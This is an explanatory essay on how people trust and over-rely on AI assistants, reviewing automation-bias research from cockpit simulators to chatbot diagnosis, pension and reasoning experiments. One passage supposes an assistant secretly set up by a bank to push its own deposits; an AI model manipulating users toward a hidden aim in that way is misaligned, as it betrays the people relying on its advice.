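# Trust and over-reliance: why people accept recommendations from a familiar AI assistant

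## Trust, reliance and over-reliance

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, is a computer program that answers questions and gives advice in ordinary language. Suppose a woman asks one which savings product to choose. It recommends a two-year fixed-term deposit and gives a few sensible-sounding reasons, and she opens the account that afternoon without looking at anything else. Psychologists and engineers have studied similar behavior for decades, first with autopilots and factory controls and more recently with chatbots. They describe it using several distinct terms that people tend to use interchangeably in everyday speech.

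Chatbot use is common enough to give over-reliance many chances to occur. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in the United States in February 2026 and found that about half use chatbots. About 24% use them daily and 25% less often (Pew Research Center, *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily*, 2026). Daily use is 34% among people aged 30 to 49 and 7% among those 65 and older (Pew Research Center, *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily*, 2026). About four in ten adults use chatbots to look for information, 13% to get news and one in ten for emotional support, while 38% of employed adults use them for tasks at work. ABC News (2026), reporting on the same survey, gave figures of 20% for medical advice and 20% for diet and fitness information. It described these as shares of chatbot users, but Pew's report counts all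 adults. The survey covers only one country and measures use rather than reliance, and people who ask a chatbot for advice may well ignore it.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In 2004, Lee and See's *Trust in automation* defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, "will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Both conditions hold for the saver, because she cannot be sure that the deposit suits her, and choosing it may cost her if she needs the money early.

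Reliance is a behaviour, in this case opening the account. Lee and See link trust to reliance using a model from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. A person's beliefs about the assistant (it got last year's tax question right, say) shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention to follow the advice, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Circumstances often interfere, so in Lee and See's phrase, trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". The saver might trust the assistant but not follow its advice because she can't get through the bank's application form. She might also follow the advice with little trust in the assistant, because the offer closes at midnight and comparing forty accounts is tedious.

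Whether the assistant deserved her trust or her reliance depends on its trustworthiness: how accurate its advice is and whether it works towards the user's goals. An assistant that a bank had secretly set up to push its own deposits would fail the second test however good its arithmetic, because it would be manipulating the user, which means influencing them to serve a hidden aim. Lee and See call the match between a person's trust and the machine's actual abilities calibration, and they give examples of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

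### The four outcomes

Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can accept or reject it, which gives four cases.

| | The person accepts the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate self-reliance |

The deposit suits the saver if she can leave the money alone for two years. If she will need it in the spring and accepts the recommendation, she over-relies. If the deposit suits her but she turns it down because she once caught the assistant in an error, she under-relies and loses the interest. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) also treat over-reliance as a behaviour rather than a feeling, and add that it is typically unintentional. The term does not specify a cause. The saver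 might over-rely because of automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's recommendation over other evidence because it comes from a machine, or simply because she is in a hurry.

Researchers also use "over-reliance" for a pattern over many decisions, in which a person accepts advice more often than its accuracy warrants. A high acceptance rate alone does not establish this. If an assistant is right on 95 questions out of 100 and a user accepts every answer, she accepts five wrong ones. If another assistant is right on only 50 and its user accepts 70 answers, at least 20 of those are wrong. The first user has the smaller problem despite her higher acceptance rate, and simply rejecting more answers would not help her. If she rejected ten at random, she would on average avoid half an error and lose nine and a half correct answers. She would benefit from being able to tell wrong answers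 from right ones, an ability central to the definition of appropriate reliance that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) adopts from earlier work.

People can also agree with advice that did not influence them. If the saver had settled on a fixed-term deposit before she opened the chat, her "acceptance" does not show whether the advice had any effect. Most experiments therefore ask for the person's own answer, show the advice, and then ask for a final answer. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a sequence of this kind. Researchers still disagree about how to count over-reliance when a person starts out wrong, receives wrong advice and stays wrong. Some count this as over-reliance because the final answer follows a bad recommendation, while others exclude it because the advice changed nothing. Raees and Papangelis found about ten studies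 using each approach, so two papers can report different amounts of over-reliance from identical behaviour.

Under-reliance can be a more common error than over-reliance. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) examined teams that answered questions with AI systems available. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help, while wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. But this over-reliance rate rose above 10% when the AI systems agreed on the same wrong answer.

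### Switch rate and weight of advice

The switch rate, which some papers call the switch fraction, is the share of disagreements in which a person abandons their own answer for the advice. Suppose a user answers 20 two-option questions and then sees an assistant's answers. Her answers differ from the assistant's on 8 questions, and she switches to the assistant's answer on 6 of them. Her switch rate is 6/8, or 75%. Her final answers match the assistant's on 18 of the 20, an agreement rate of 90%, but 12 of those matched before she saw any advice.

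The switch rate excludes accidental agreement but does not measure whether users were right to switch. Suppose the assistant is right in 5 of the 8 disagreements and wrong in 3. One user switches on all 5 good answers and 1 bad one, while another switches on 3 good answers and all 3 bad ones. Both have a switch rate of 75%. To distinguish them, researchers sort the disagreements by who was right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists the resulting outcomes as correct AI reliance, incorrect self-reliance, over-reliance and correct self-reliance. These outcomes are used to calculate two ratios. Relative AI reliance is the share of good advice that a person accepted after starting out wrong, which is 5 out of 5 for the first user and 3 out of 5 for the second. Relative self-reliance is the share of bad advice that a person resisted after starting out right, which is 2 out of 3 for the first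 user and 0 out of 3 for the second.

Many questions call for a number, and there people can move part of the way. Weight of advice measures how far:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the saver guesses that her deposit will earn 100 dollars in interest, the assistant estimates 200, and she settles on 170. The weight is (170 − 100) ÷ (200 − 100), or 0.7. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, 0.5 means she averaged the two estimates, and 1 means she adopted the advice. If the advice equals her first estimate, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. Whether 0.7 is too much depends on what the deposit actually earns. Moving toward the advice cuts her error from 50 to 20 if the deposit earns 150, but raises it from 10 to 60 if the deposit earns 110.

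The weight people give to AI advice varies between experiments. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants made forecasts, and when they saw advice from a single "enterprise" AI, they moved 0.38 of the way towards it on average, giving more weight to their own judgement. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes an experiment in which people gave ChatGPT's estimates more weight than their own first guesses. They gave the advice less weight when its explanation hinted that it might be poor. Whether either result shows under-reliance or over-reliance depends on how good the advice was.

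### When ratings and behaviour part

Many studies ask people how much they trust an assistant, which is easier than tracking their decisions, but the ratings can mislead about behaviour. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, collected both ratings and decisions from the same people. In their first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI. The researchers had told the model which answer to defend. For one group, it defended the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and the students learned the correct answer after each one. In the fifth conversation, the model always opposed the student's own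 answer, and 61% of this group switched to its answer. Afterwards, these students rated how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, giving an average of 2.5 out of 7. They had also noticed its errors, rating how often it had said incorrect things at 5.6 out of 7.

So people who thought poorly of an assistant mostly did what it recommended. Several details make this less surprising. The students gave the rating after the fifth conversation, so it may not match what they thought when they switched. It also asked about their intention to follow advice, which comes one step after trust in Lee and See's chain. The fifth question was also one on which the student had been especially unsure, with an average confidence of 21%, and someone that unsure may change an answer without being persuaded. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of this as (1 − c) ÷ 2, where c is confidence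 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a confidence of 0.21 the chance is about 40%, so the 61% should be compared with 40% rather than with zero. Some of the switches were also improvements, because in the fifth conversation the researchers assigned the model the correct answer for about half of the students.

Groups that rated their assistant higher also followed it more often. Students whose assistant had been right every time rated it 4.1 and followed it 95% of the time, compared with 3.9 and 80% for students whose assistant had been right half the time. From the ratings alone, a researcher would have ranked the three assistants correctly but badly underestimated how many students the worst one could still persuade.

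Trust and reliance can also differ in other ways. In interviews and think-aloud sessions for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more but relied more on AI, which they considered a weaker source of knowledge but easier to approach. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants preferred the AI's advice to a person's, but their decisions about donating money showed no visible difference between AI advice, human advice and no advice.

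### Measuring over-reliance in conversation

Switch rate and weight of advice both assume a single recommendation and a single decision. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that conversation with a chatbot doesn't fit this assumption. The saver might instead talk to the assistant for half an hour. It makes the case for a fixed deposit and for an index fund but declines to choose between them. She likes its argument about inflation, distrusts its figures on fees, and ends up choosing an account it mentioned only in passing. She gave no first answer to compare with her final one, and it isn't obvious which part of the conversation she accepted.

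Ibrahim and colleagues propose several replacements. Researchers could follow a whole session and record what the user adopts at each turn. For written work, they could compare the user's draft with the final text by counting edits or measuring how close the sentences are in meaning. To separate fluent answers from correct ones, they could plant errors in a controlled study, plot how often people rely on answers against how often those answers are right, and log whether people check. Where no answer key exists, as with career or relationship advice, they could look at outcomes, if necessary days or weeks later. Over-reliance then means that a person relied on the assistant and did not get the result they wanted.

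That last definition can misclassify reasonable decisions, because a sound recommendation can turn out badly. If interest rates jump a month after the saver locks her money away, she will wish she had waited, and her reasonable decision would count as over-reliance under the outcome test. It seems safer to apply the test across many decisions, where luck can even out, than to any single one.

Ibrahim and colleagues also concede that there is little empirical evidence so far of over-reliance on chatbots in ordinary use, which they attribute partly to a lack of suitable measures. They may be right, but evidence would also be scarce if the problem were small. Chat logs offer some of the missing data. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to classify 368,644 user replies to checkable claims or recommendations, in conversations that people had shared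 publicly or agreed to donate. In 28.7% of the replies, the user asked for support or disputed the answer. In the other 71.3%, the user carried on, which Biswas and Lin call accepting. They caution that this reveals neither private trust nor whether the answer was correct. The logs also don't record source clicks or independent browsing. The 71.3% may therefore come from people who relied on the answer sensibly, people who believed an error and people who checked for themselves, and nobody can tell from the transcripts how many there were of each.

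## Automation bias

Chat logs cannot show whether a user checked an answer before carrying on. In an experiment, researchers can plant errors in the advice, give people the means to catch them and count how many they catch. Researchers first did this with cockpit computers. In the 1990s Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, ran a series of experiments on what they called automation bias.

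Skitka and Mosier distinguished two kinds of error. A person makes an omission error when she fails to notice a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a driver misses a road closure that her satnav did not announce. She makes a commission error when she follows a machine's instruction without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it, as when she follows her satnav the wrong way down a one-way street. Both can happen with a chatbot. If the saver's assistant leaves out the penalty for early withdrawal and she never looks for one, she makes an omission error, even if everything in its answer is true.

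### Errors in a simulated cockpit

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft. It reported that people without the computer outperformed those who had a very reliable but imperfect one. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes a similar experiment in detail, with results more favourable to the computer.

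Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. Skitka warned this group that the aid could miss events or give faulty instructions, and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Across 100 events, the aid was right 88 times, missed the event 6 times and gave a wrong instruction 6 times.

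Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Students also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

On average, the students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so overestimating the aid does not explain their errors. Skitka found more errors among students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and the map.

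The aid still improved their performance overall. The table gives the average number of correct responses. Skitka does not report the last entry in the "wrong instruction" row, but it can be inferred from the totals.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
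| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students gave about 11 more correct responses where the aid worked and about 6 fewer where it failed. If they had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, it would have stopped helping them overall once it failed on roughly one event in five. Relying on the aid was therefore reasonable in general, even though the students over-relied on it in particular cases.

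### Complacency and unread gauges

The students with the aid may have looked at their gauges less often. Researchers call this complacency, meaning reduced monitoring of an automated process. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias, which earlier authors had usually considered separately. They found that complacency occurs when people do several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A complacent pilot can miss a falling fuel gauge even when the computer has given no advice.

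Omission errors are hard to classify. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link automation bias to incorrect advice and treat missing advice as a separate kind of failure. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to using the word "over-reliance" for omission errors. They argue that several mechanisms can lead people to miss what an alerting system missed, and that organisations that blame over-reliance tend to respond with training or new procedures, which address only some of the causes.

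Commission errors might also come from a failure to check the gauges. A student who obeyed a false alarm may have read the gauge and believed the computer instead, or may never have read it. Skitka tried to separate these explanations with written scenarios. In one, 70 students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed engine 2 failing. They chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, each stating how reliable the computer and the gauges were. Skitka scored each choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so the students as a group had no preference for the computer. They mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. Scenarios about a car and a nuclear reactor gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04.

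Skitka concluded that students in the flight simulator had failed to check their gauges, rather than reading them and dismissing what they showed. If so, the name "automation bias" is slightly misleading, because people who have the evidence in front of them do not favour the machine simply because it is a machine. The students' error resembles what some chatbot researchers call cognitive surrender, adopting an AI's answer without forming a judgement of one's own. But the scenarios were also much easier than the flights, because the students had no joystick to manage and Skitka told them exactly how far to trust each source.

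In the car and reactor scenarios, students tended to follow whichever source called for action, which suggests another cause of commission errors. In the reactor scenario, they leaned towards the computer when it recommended a shutdown (an average of 0.36) and towards the gauges when the gauges indicated one (−0.38). The aid in the flight simulator consistently told students to do something, so some of them may have obeyed it because they were inclined to act.

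In another experiment, Skitka tested whether a second crew member or reminders would reduce errors, using 48 students who flew alone and 48 pairs. A second crew member made no detectable difference to omission or commission errors. Displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction made no detectable difference either, nor did telling students during training that they must check. These reminders should have helped if students had merely forgotten to look at the gauges. Explaining the two kinds of error to students reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of 6, but did not reduce omission errors.

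### A trial with trained physicians

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, which included practice in evaluating the models' output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could choose to consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional reference sources. For 22 physicians, chosen at random, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. The other 22 could consult unaltered recommendations.

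Three other physicians graded the answers without knowing who had received which version. They scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% in the group with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% in the group with errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians given unaltered recommendations put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given erroneous ones, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points. According to the medical digest NEJM Clinician, about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

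These averages include the three cases without errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the difference on the three with errors was about 28 points.

Qazi and colleagues attribute the lower scores to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information harms reasoning whatever its source. A physician might also follow a wrong diagnosis in a referral letter, and nobody would call that automation bias. The trial cannot settle the disagreement, because both groups received their advice from ChatGPT rather than from a person.

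Some of the 14-point difference may come from lacking good advice rather than from being misled by bad advice. The comparison group had good advice on the three cases where the other group had flawed recommendations. A physician who opened the flawed recommendations, recognised them as wrong and worked alone could still have scored below a colleague with good advice. A third group with no advice would have shown how much of the difference came from losing good advice.

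*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning over conventional resources, although the model did well on its own. That looks like under-reliance, and if good advice helped the physicians in Pakistan equally little, the planted errors must account for most of the difference. However, the same paper mentions recent work suggesting that AI training makes such help more useful, and the physicians in Pakistan had received 20 hours of it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial, with 72 physicians, of a way to reduce automation bias.

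An experiment with radiologists produced much larger drops. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating. Here too, everyone believed that the suggestions came from a machine, in this case a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The review also describes it as plausible that a chatbot's assured language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly.

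### The same advice from a machine and a person

An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving people the same wrong advice under different labels. Suppose 100 physicians read a wrong diagnosis attributed to ChatGPT, and another 100 read the same diagnosis attributed to a colleague. If 40 in the ChatGPT group and 25 in the colleague group adopt it, the machine label accounts for 15 of the 40. If 40 in each group adopt it, the label has no effect, and Zwaan and colleagues are right. The researchers would also need a group without advice, because some physicians would reach the wrong diagnosis by themselves. They would then need to repeat the comparison with correct advice to see whether the machine label makes people less discerning or more willing to accept any advice.

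Several research groups, including Jones and colleagues, have compared human and AI advisers. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment similar to the one described above. In the main comparison, 436 people in the United States each did one of four tasks: identifying the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether an online comment was sarcastic, or whether a person in census data earned at least 50,000 dollars a year. Participants marked an answer on a sliding scale, saw advice, and answered again. The advice came from the averaged answers of earlier human participants. The researchers presented it to some people as AI advice and to others as human advice, and told both groups that it was 80% accurate.

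The table shows how often people changed their answer after seeing the advice, and which adviser they expected, on average, to be better at the task.

| Task | Moved after "human" advice | Moved after "AI" advice | Expected to do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of a painting | 46.0% | 52.3% | AI |
| City in a photograph | 48.2% | 54.5% | AI |
| Income | 41.8% | 47.5% | AI |
| Sarcasm | 39.8% | 34.0% | People |

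The AI label raised the rate at which people changed their answer by about six points on three tasks and lowered it by about six on the fourth. Among people who changed their answer, the size of the change did not differ detectably between the two labels. Vodrahalli and colleagues infer that people first decide whether to use advice and then how far to change their answer, and that the label affects only the first decision.

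A six-point effect is small compared with the 40% to 48% of cases in which people changed their answers after advice from a human. This supports Zwaan and colleagues, since most of the influence would remain if a person gave the advice. The evidence is inconclusive, however, because these percentages combine right and wrong advice, and a label could affect each differently. On the three tasks where the AI label increased acceptance, it also helped people. With paintings, for example, accuracy rose by 11.8 points after advice labelled "AI" and 7.1 points after advice labelled "human".

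Vodrahalli and colleagues also asked 37 dermatologists whether they would biopsy skin lesions shown in photographs, this time with advice from a real AI model. The dermatologists moved their answers in 29.7% of cases when the advice was labeled as AI and 29.8% when it was labeled as human, and their accuracy rose by about six points under both labels. Vodrahalli and colleagues note that an earlier study by Gaube and colleagues found similar benefits from human and AI advice among radiologists reading chest X-rays. These comparisons give little sign that professionals are more swayed by advice because it comes from a machine. But 37 dermatologists are too few to rule out a moderate difference in either direction. The human adviser was also a stranger, and a dermatologist might give more weight to a colleague she knows.

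### Aversion, appreciation and partial acceptance

The lower acceptance of "AI" advice about sarcasm is an example of algorithm aversion. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) summarises the conflicting research. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) and Castelo and colleagues (2019) found that people relied less on an algorithm's judgement than on a person's, even when the algorithm performed better. Logg and colleagues (2019) found the opposite, which is called algorithm appreciation.

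Either tendency can coexist with over-reliance or under-reliance. If the saver moves her estimate of her interest 40% of the way towards an AI's and 30% of the way towards a bank clerk's, she shows algorithm appreciation because she gives the AI more weight. But if the AI's estimate is exactly right, she also under-relies on it.

Choi and colleagues measured how much people change their choices after seeing an AI recommendation when the stakes resemble those of a real financial decision. They recruited 400 employed adults in South Korea, aged 35 to 55, who had workplace pensions and bore the investment risk themselves. Participants divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, using a table of past returns and risks. They then saw a portfolio recommended by an AI system and could revise their own. A simulation of each final portfolio determined a bonus of up to 30,000 won,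 so both risk and return affected their pay.

Half of the participants received an aggressive recommendation from GPT-4 Turbo, and half received a conservative one from GPT-4o. Both models used the same product table. The aggressive portfolio put 30% into one of the riskiest products, compared with 5% in the conservative one. The aggressive portfolio's expected annual return was 3.12 percentage points higher, and its volatility was 6.26 points higher. Participants knew that an AI had made the recommendation but not which model.

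To measure the influence of the advice, Choi and colleagues placed every portfolio on a line between the two recommendations:

position = ((A − C) · (p − C)) ÷ |A − C|²

Here A, C and p are lists of eleven percentages, for the aggressive recommendation, the conservative recommendation and the participant's portfolio. The dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding the products. The conservative recommendation has position 0, the aggressive one 1, and an even mixture of the two 0.5. The two groups' average positions would have differed by 1 if everyone had copied the recommendation they received, and by about 0 if everyone had ignored it, because participants were assigned to the groups at random.

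After adjustment for their starting portfolios, participants who received different recommendations ended up 0.37 apart (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.43), meaning that about 37% of the difference between the recommendations carried over into their choices. 81% of participants revised their portfolios, and 95% of those who did moved towards the recommendation, covering about half of the suggested distance. Adding a short explanation of the recommendation made no reliable difference.

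The advice therefore changed how much risk people took, depending on which of two quite different portfolios they saw, but it did not detectably improve their return relative to that risk. This is only weak evidence of over-reliance, because neither recommendation was wrong. Some participants also overrated their own choices. About 27% believed that their original portfolio offered a higher return and lower risk than the recommendation, but this was true of only 3%. These participants revised as much as everyone else, but less of their revision went towards the AI's portfolio.

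Choi and colleagues did not include a human adviser, so their experiment cannot show aversion or appreciation. They note that people who receive advice from another person also typically move towards it while giving too much weight to their first judgement.

### What decides which tendency appears

Whether people follow advice depends partly on who they believe is better at the task. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' data, a one-standard-deviation increase in a person's belief in her adviser's advantage raised the odds that she would change her answer by about 28%. This can explain, but only partly, why the AI label helped with paintings and hurt with sarcasm. When the researchers repeated the painting task but described the advice as 65% accurate, the link with belief disappeared, and when they described it as 95% accurate, the link reversed.

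People's initial confidence in their own answer mattered more. A one-standard-deviation increase in it cut the odds of changing their answer by about 44%. Dermatologists with more years of practice were also less likely to change their answers, much as Dratsch's most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than the others. According to Choi and colleagues, some studies have found that people resist algorithms less when they keep some say over the final decision.

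People do not necessarily give more weight to better advice. Choi and colleagues cite Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), who found that when people combine an algorithm's forecast with their own, the weight they give each depends only weakly on which is more informative. Someone who always moves 40% of the way from their own forecast to the algorithm's will rely too little on an excellent algorithm and too much on a poor one. Researchers who test this person with excellent advice will report aversion to it, and those who plant errors will report bias towards it, even though the person behaved the same way in both experiments.

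The setting also affects what people have to weigh against the advice. In the pension experiment, participants had to construct a portfolio before they saw the AI's, and the screen then showed both side by side. In Skitka's scenarios, the gauge readings appeared in the same story as the computer's advice. People in these studies still gave considerable weight to their own judgement or the other evidence. The students in the flight simulator had to look away from the target they were tracking to check a gauge, and they followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions. No experiment here varied these conditions while holding the advice and the task fixed, so the comparison is only suggestive. But a person who asks a chatbot a question has usually not written down her own answer first, and she would have to look elsewhere for any evidence against the chatbot's answer.

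## Why answers go unchecked

Checking an answer takes effort and usually changes nothing. After reading the recommendation for a two-year deposit, the saver could look up the bank's terms on early withdrawal and compare its rate with a few others, which might take half an hour. The expected benefit is the chance that the answer is wrong, multiplied by the chance that she would notice the error, multiplied by what the error would cost her. Checking is worthwhile if that benefit exceeds the value of her half hour. Biswas and Lin similarly cite research that treats looking for evidence as a choice people weigh against time and effort. Leaving an answer unchecked is therefore often sensible, particularly when little depends on it.

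Anyone deciding whether to check an answer has to estimate the chance that it is wrong, but a chatbot's answer offers few clues. When people work out a problem themselves, getting stuck or hesitating warns them that they may be wrong. According to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), instant and fluent AI answers weaken these signals, especially for novices. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) describes students who mistake text that reads easily for material they have understood. Good writing also used to be a rough guide to competence. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) points out that novices, whose own essays typically show their inexperience, can use AI to produce text that looks like an expert's.

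A complete answer can also make checking seem unnecessary without making it easier. A web search shows the saver several pages to compare, while a chatbot usually gives her one finished answer. In the conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, 31.9% of the answers appealed to research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. Their software sometimes flagged such appeals wrongly, but after a rough correction, appeals to authority still outnumbered web addresses by about 16 to 1.

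### Surrender, delegation and automation bias

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School distinguish cognitive surrender from deliberate delegation, which psychologists call cognitive offloading. If the saver asks an assistant to calculate the interest on three deposits and weighs the results against her need for cash, she delegates the arithmetic but makes the decision herself. If she asks which deposit to choose and adopts the reply as her own view, she surrenders. Automation bias requires competing evidence. She would show it if the bank's leaflet mentioned a withdrawal penalty, the assistant said there was none, and she believed the assistant because it is a computer.

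In all three cases an observer would see only that she opened an account, so researchers have to infer surrender from behaviour and can misclassify someone who thought carefully about a wrong answer and found it convincing. Shaw and Nave (2026) also say in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* that surrender is not inherently irrational, since deferring to a system that performs better than you may be the best available choice.

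### The Wharton experiments

Shaw and Nave ran three main experiments using seven questions from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong answer to each question, with a short explanation. Participants were free to ignore it. The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether rewards and feedback would make people more careful. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. Everyone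 in this experiment also answered one question without the chatbot, for comparison.

The table shows the percentage of questions that people answered correctly, including those on which they never opened the chat.

| Group | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
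| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment in Shaw and Nave's paper, people followed 79.8% of the wrong answers they received from an AI chat, which The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* rounds to 80%. Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds* instead gives 73.2%, the figure across all the experiments. Both percentages count only questions on which the participant had opened the chat. In the first experiment, people opened it on 52.8% of the questions for which it would give a wrong answer, so they followed a wrong answer on about 42% of all such questions.

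Even the 79.8% overstates how many answers the chatbot made wrong, because many people would have chosen the tempting answer without it. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all questions. If the whole loss came from the 52.8% of questions on which people opened the chat, accuracy on those fell by about 27 points. So out of every 80 times people followed wrong advice, the chatbot may have turned a right answer into a wrong one about 27 times. In the other 53 cases, people would probably have been wrong anyway, though a better chatbot could have corrected them.

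Access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of its answers were wrong. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence in each answer separately, and Shaw and Nave found no reliable difference between questions where the chatbot was right and questions where it was wrong.

The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per question. On a question without the chatbot, accuracy was 32.6% with the time limit and 46.9% without it. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, the limit lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the chatbot was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. The limit did not clearly make people more willing to accept wrong advice. They followed 72.3% of wrong answers with the limit and 74.6% without it. A pooled analysis of the experiments found that people under time pressure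 were more likely to follow a wrong answer than to replace it with the right one, but the estimate was very imprecise.

Rewards and feedback had a larger effect. People rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20.0% in the group without rewards or feedback, and they also followed right answers slightly more often. The comparison of effort and benefit predicts this, because an error now meant missing a reward. But the table also shows that rewards and feedback raised accuracy by about 22 points when people worked unaided and by only about 15 when the chatbot was wrong. Wrong advice still left these people about 19 points below their unaided accuracy. Shaw and Nave introduced the rewards and the feedback together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Outside the experiment, most chatbot users don't learn within seconds that they have been misled.

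### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Someone who cannot judge an answer can still say "I don't know". Valerio Capraro of the University of Milan-Bicocca and two colleagues tested whether people still do this when offered AI help. Their paper, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that a language model was unlikely to have learned from text, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong.

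Participants could request the AI's answer in the first four experiments in the table, while in the last it appeared automatically. In some groups, people gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and "I don't know" cost nothing. The percentages show how often people said they did not know, left the answer blank or typed something meaningless.

| Experiment | People | No AI | AI | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
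|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 843 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 853 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

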